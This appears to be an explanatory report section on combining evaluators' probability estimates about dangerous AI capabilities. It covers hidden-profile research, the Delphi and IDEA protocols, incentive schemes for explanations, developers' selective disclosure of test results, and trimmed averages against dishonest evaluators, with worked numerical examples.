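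Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members had all of it, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater proportion of that time on shared information. Groups that pooled more of their unique information made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same pattern when groups of three chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

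But mentioning a piece of evidence isn't always enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that most people whose own information was misleading failed to identify the right option, because they judged new information by whether it fitted their existing preference. A developer's staff could judge an unexpected result from an outside tester in the same way.

Using AI systems as evaluators wouldn't avoid the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models, with some tasks adapted from the human studies. According to *Consilience* (2026), such groups reproduce many of the human failures, and adding more models or rounds of discussion doesn't reliably help.

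These experiments exaggerate the usual danger in one respect, because the researchers arranged the information to mislead every member. In the running example, A and B have each found evidence for the same claim, so even a poor discussion would leave them on the right side of 50%. The closest parallel in AI evaluation would be a panel whose members have all read the same reassuring report, while each also knows of a different worrying result that seems minor on its own. A chair could ask each member to begin with the evidence only she has seen, which an evidence register would identify.

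### Delphi and IDEA

Structured methods are meant to provide the benefit of discussion without the pressure to agree. The best known is the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. Experts give their opinions separately, with reasons. The organiser circulates the reasons, and the experts answer again, for as many rounds as necessary. An expert with private evidence can share it with everyone by including it in her written reasons, without having to compete for a turn to speak.

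*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups did better than simple averages of separate judgements in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. These counts favour Delphi but don't show how large the differences were.

The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines written rounds with a real discussion. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, describe the steps:

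1. Each expert researches the question alone.
2. Each gives an anonymous probability, with a lower and an upper bound, and explains it.
3. The experts see a plot of everyone's estimates, together with the explanations.
4. They discuss their differences and "consider the opposite", looking for reasons why the claim might be true and reasons why it might be false.
5. Each gives a second anonymous estimate.
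6. The organiser combines the second estimates by formula, often a plain average.

The organisers discourage consensus because forcing people to agree can hide real differences of opinion (Hanea and Nane, 2019, *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*). Experts share their data and sources as well as their reasoning, so they have two chances to reveal private evidence, in their written explanations and in the discussion. The method doesn't oblige them to reveal anything, and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may have to leave out her best evidence both times.

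Many organisers who combine judgements by formula avoid discussion, because it can make the experts' errors more alike. Hanea and Nane say that very few studies have looked into this, and even fewer found it harmful. An organiser can limit the risk by keeping the estimates each expert made before hearing the others.

It is less clear how much the IDEA discussion improves accuracy. Hanea and colleagues use the second estimates, which they consider better because the experts have by then heard the others' arguments and re-examined their own evidence. This gives a reason to expect an improvement but does not measure it. The researchers also compared ways of combining estimates on three datasets, two of them from the IDEA protocol. Their methods gave extra weight to experts who, for example, reasoned more fully or were more willing to change their minds. Most of these methods beat the plain average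 and the median, although most were very similar to each other in accuracy.

Discussion also changes which combining rule is right. In the overlapping version of the running example, A and B's estimates of 60% and 75% should be combined into 86% before they talk. If they tell each other everything, both should then say 86%, and a plain average of their new estimates is correct. Extremizing the new estimates would count the same evidence again.

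Only one evaluator may be able to share all their evidence. Suppose A tells B everything, but B can't reveal the developer's internal results. B moves to 86% while A stays at 60%. The average is 73%, which is lower than B's original report. The evidence is now nested, meaning B has seen everything A has, so the aggregator should use B's figure alone, even if the plan was to average the second round.

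### Paying for explanations as well as probabilities

Writing an explanation takes time and may give away an advantage, so evaluators need a reason to do it. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) say that no known method rewarded people for explaining their beliefs, and they design one that does.

Explanations are valuable because they help evaluators avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose B doesn't know whether A has read the published report. If A says only "60%", B can't tell whether the combined answer is 86% or 95%. If A explains that she began with the published report, B knows not to count it again.

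In their model, each expert's evidence is made up of pieces that other experts may also have, and an expert who gives an explanation reveals the separate pieces. The table uses their formulas to show how many fully independent experts a group is worth when any two members share half their evidence.

| Experts | Probabilities only | With explanations, if new evidence soon runs out | With explanations, if everyone shares the same half |
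|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The figures for probabilities alone follow the earlier formula for correlated evaluators, so they never exceed 2 independent experts. When experts also share explanations, the gain depends on how their evidence overlaps. If all the experts have read the same report and each has done separate tests, each new expert counts as half an independent one. If later experts mostly repeat different parts of what earlier ones knew, the explanations add little.

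In the payment scheme, experts report one at a time to a supervisor, who states an updated probability after each report. Each expert can read all the earlier reports. Once the outcome is known, the supervisor's score is the logarithm of the probability the supervisor gave to that outcome. The supervisor earns more for a higher score, and each expert earns the improvement her report made to that score.

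For example, A raises the supervisor's probability for the claim from 20% to 60%, and B then raises it to 86%. If the claim is true, A earns ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 and B earns ln(0.857/0.60) = 0.36. If it is false, A loses 0.69 and B loses 1.03. B thinks the claim is 86% likely, so she expects to gain about 0.16 on average. If she had only repeated the published report that A had already explained, she wouldn't have changed the supervisor's probability and would have earned nothing.

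A's explanation helps B and the supervisor later on, but it doesn't increase A's own payment, because her 60% alone would have moved the supervisor just as far. The supervisor therefore has to commit in advance to ignoring any probability that comes without an explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that giving honest probabilities and explanations is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to behave differently.

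The scheme would be hard to apply to dangerous capabilities because the payments depend on finding out the truth, though Srinivasan and colleagues also discuss a version that doesn't require this. A developer may also have far more to gain from releasing a model than any such payment could offset. The commitment to ignore unexplained numbers is easier to adopt. A government institute could refuse to count a developer's probability unless the developer lists the evidence behind it.

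### When the developer chooses what to show

The developer usually knows most about its model, and it decides what outsiders see. Economists have studied the same problem with sellers who know the quality of their goods. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that if a seller can withhold information but can't lie about it, buyers should treat silence as bad news.

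Suppose a developer has a test result that would lead any reader to put the probability of a dangerous capability at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The five figures are equally likely before the result is known. The developer wants readers to believe the lowest figure possible.

Suppose readers assume that a silent developer has the average result, 50%. Developers with results of 10% or 30% would then publish them. The remaining results would be 50%, 70% and 90%, which average 70%, so a developer with a 50% result would publish too. That would raise the average among silent developers to 80%, so a developer with a 70% result would also publish. Only developers with a 90% result would stay silent, so readers should interpret silence as 90%.

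This reasoning holds only if readers know the result exists, they can check what the developer publishes, and publishing has no drawbacks for the developer. The last condition often fails for AI developers because publishing their results may reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse the model.

Suppose half of all developers can't publish, for reasons unrelated to the result. A developer with a 70% or 90% result can now hide among them. The silent group contains all the developers with 70% or 90% and half of those with the other three results, so its average is 59%. Developers with 50% or less still prefer to publish if they can, and those with 70% or more prefer silence, so the pattern is stable. Silence still suggests a worse result than the original 50%, but a much better one than 90%.

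Legitimate secrecy can also be informative, because details of a dangerous capability are more hazardous to publish if the model has it. Suppose an honest developer, which never hides results to look better, has to withhold 80% of results in the top two categories and 20% of the others. Readers should then move to 66% when it is silent. If its secrecy were unrelated to the results, they would stay at 50%.

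### Five clean tests out of ten

Developers more often publish some of their results than none. Suppose a developer runs ten tests for a capability. Each test finds signs of it 50% of the time if the model has the capability and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and the results are conditionally independent. The prior probability that the model has the capability is 20%. The developer publishes five tests, none of which found anything.

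If the developer chose those five before seeing any results, each clean test has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9. Together they lower the probability to 1.3%.

Now suppose the developer always publishes the more favourable half of its tests. Readers then learn only that at least five of the ten tests were clean. That happens 62% of the time if the model has the capability and almost always if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.62 and the probability falls only to 13%.

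The third possibility is that the developer could have published as many results as it liked, and readers know that it ran ten tests. Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that it would have published a sixth clean test if it had one, so the other five must have found signs of the capability. Five positive results out of ten are 165 times more likely if the model has the capability than if it doesn't, which raises the probability that it does to 98%.

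| How the developer chose the five tests | Probability of the capability |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the results | 1.3% |
| Always shows the best half | 13% |
| Free to show every clean test | 98% |

The published evidence is identical in all three cases. An outside reviewer who read only the five clean tests and took them at face value would report 1.3%, and an aggregator who combined her figure with others would repeat the mistake. The aggregator can't correct this by reweighting her report without knowing how many tests the developer ran and how it chose the five. If the developer ran 50 and showed its best five, they would almost certainly be clean whether or not the model had the capability, and the probability should stay at 20%.

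Developers can prevent much of this ambiguity by announcing their tests in advance. Publishing the total number of tests would also help, and would reveal much less than publishing the results.

### What a reviewer can say about redactions

A reviewer who has read the unredacted version can reduce readers' uncertainty without revealing any secrets. In the example where half of developers can't publish, readers' estimate for a silent developer is 59%. They should lower it to 30% if the reviewer truthfully says the hidden result is one of the three lower ones, and raise it to 80% if she says it is one of the two higher ones.

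A reviewer's silence can also be informative if she mentions only the most important redactions, as METR did in its four-company pilot. If she always flags a result of 70% or 90%, the absence of a flag should lower readers' estimate to 30%. But if she would leave half of those results unflagged, perhaps to stay on good terms with the developer, it should lower their estimate only to 50%. Readers therefore need to know what she was free to say and what she would have considered worth flagging.

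A reviewer can also report how the developer selected its evidence. In the example with ten tests, the figure of 1.3% would be justified if the reviewer confirmed that the developer chose the five before seeing any results. It would also help if she said that she had read the other five and found nothing that changed her conclusion, but readers would then have to know her conclusion and rely on her judgement of the results.

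### Evaluators who try to mislead

So far the developer has hidden evidence but not lied. If an evaluator might report a false probability, the aggregator could use a rule that limits the harm. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider a group in which most experts give honest yes-or-no reports and up to k may report anything. The honest experts are equally well informed, but the aggregator doesn't know how their evidence is related. If the dishonest share is small enough, and errors are measured by absolute rather than squared distance, the rule with the best worst-case performance is a trimmed average, which drops the k highest and k lowest reports.

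With five evaluators and at most one liar, this means dropping the highest and lowest reports, but with only two evaluators it would leave no reports at all. An aggregator who suspects that either A or B is lying has no third report to check them against, so the aggregator has to examine their evidence instead.

Trimming also assumes that the honest evaluators are about equally well informed, which may not be true when they have unequal access. Suppose four evaluators report that a model lacks a capability, and a fifth reports that the model has it because she alone found a prompt that elicits it. Trimming drops her report and gives the same answer as if she had never tested the model. If she can share the prompt, the others can run it themselves and don't need to trust her.
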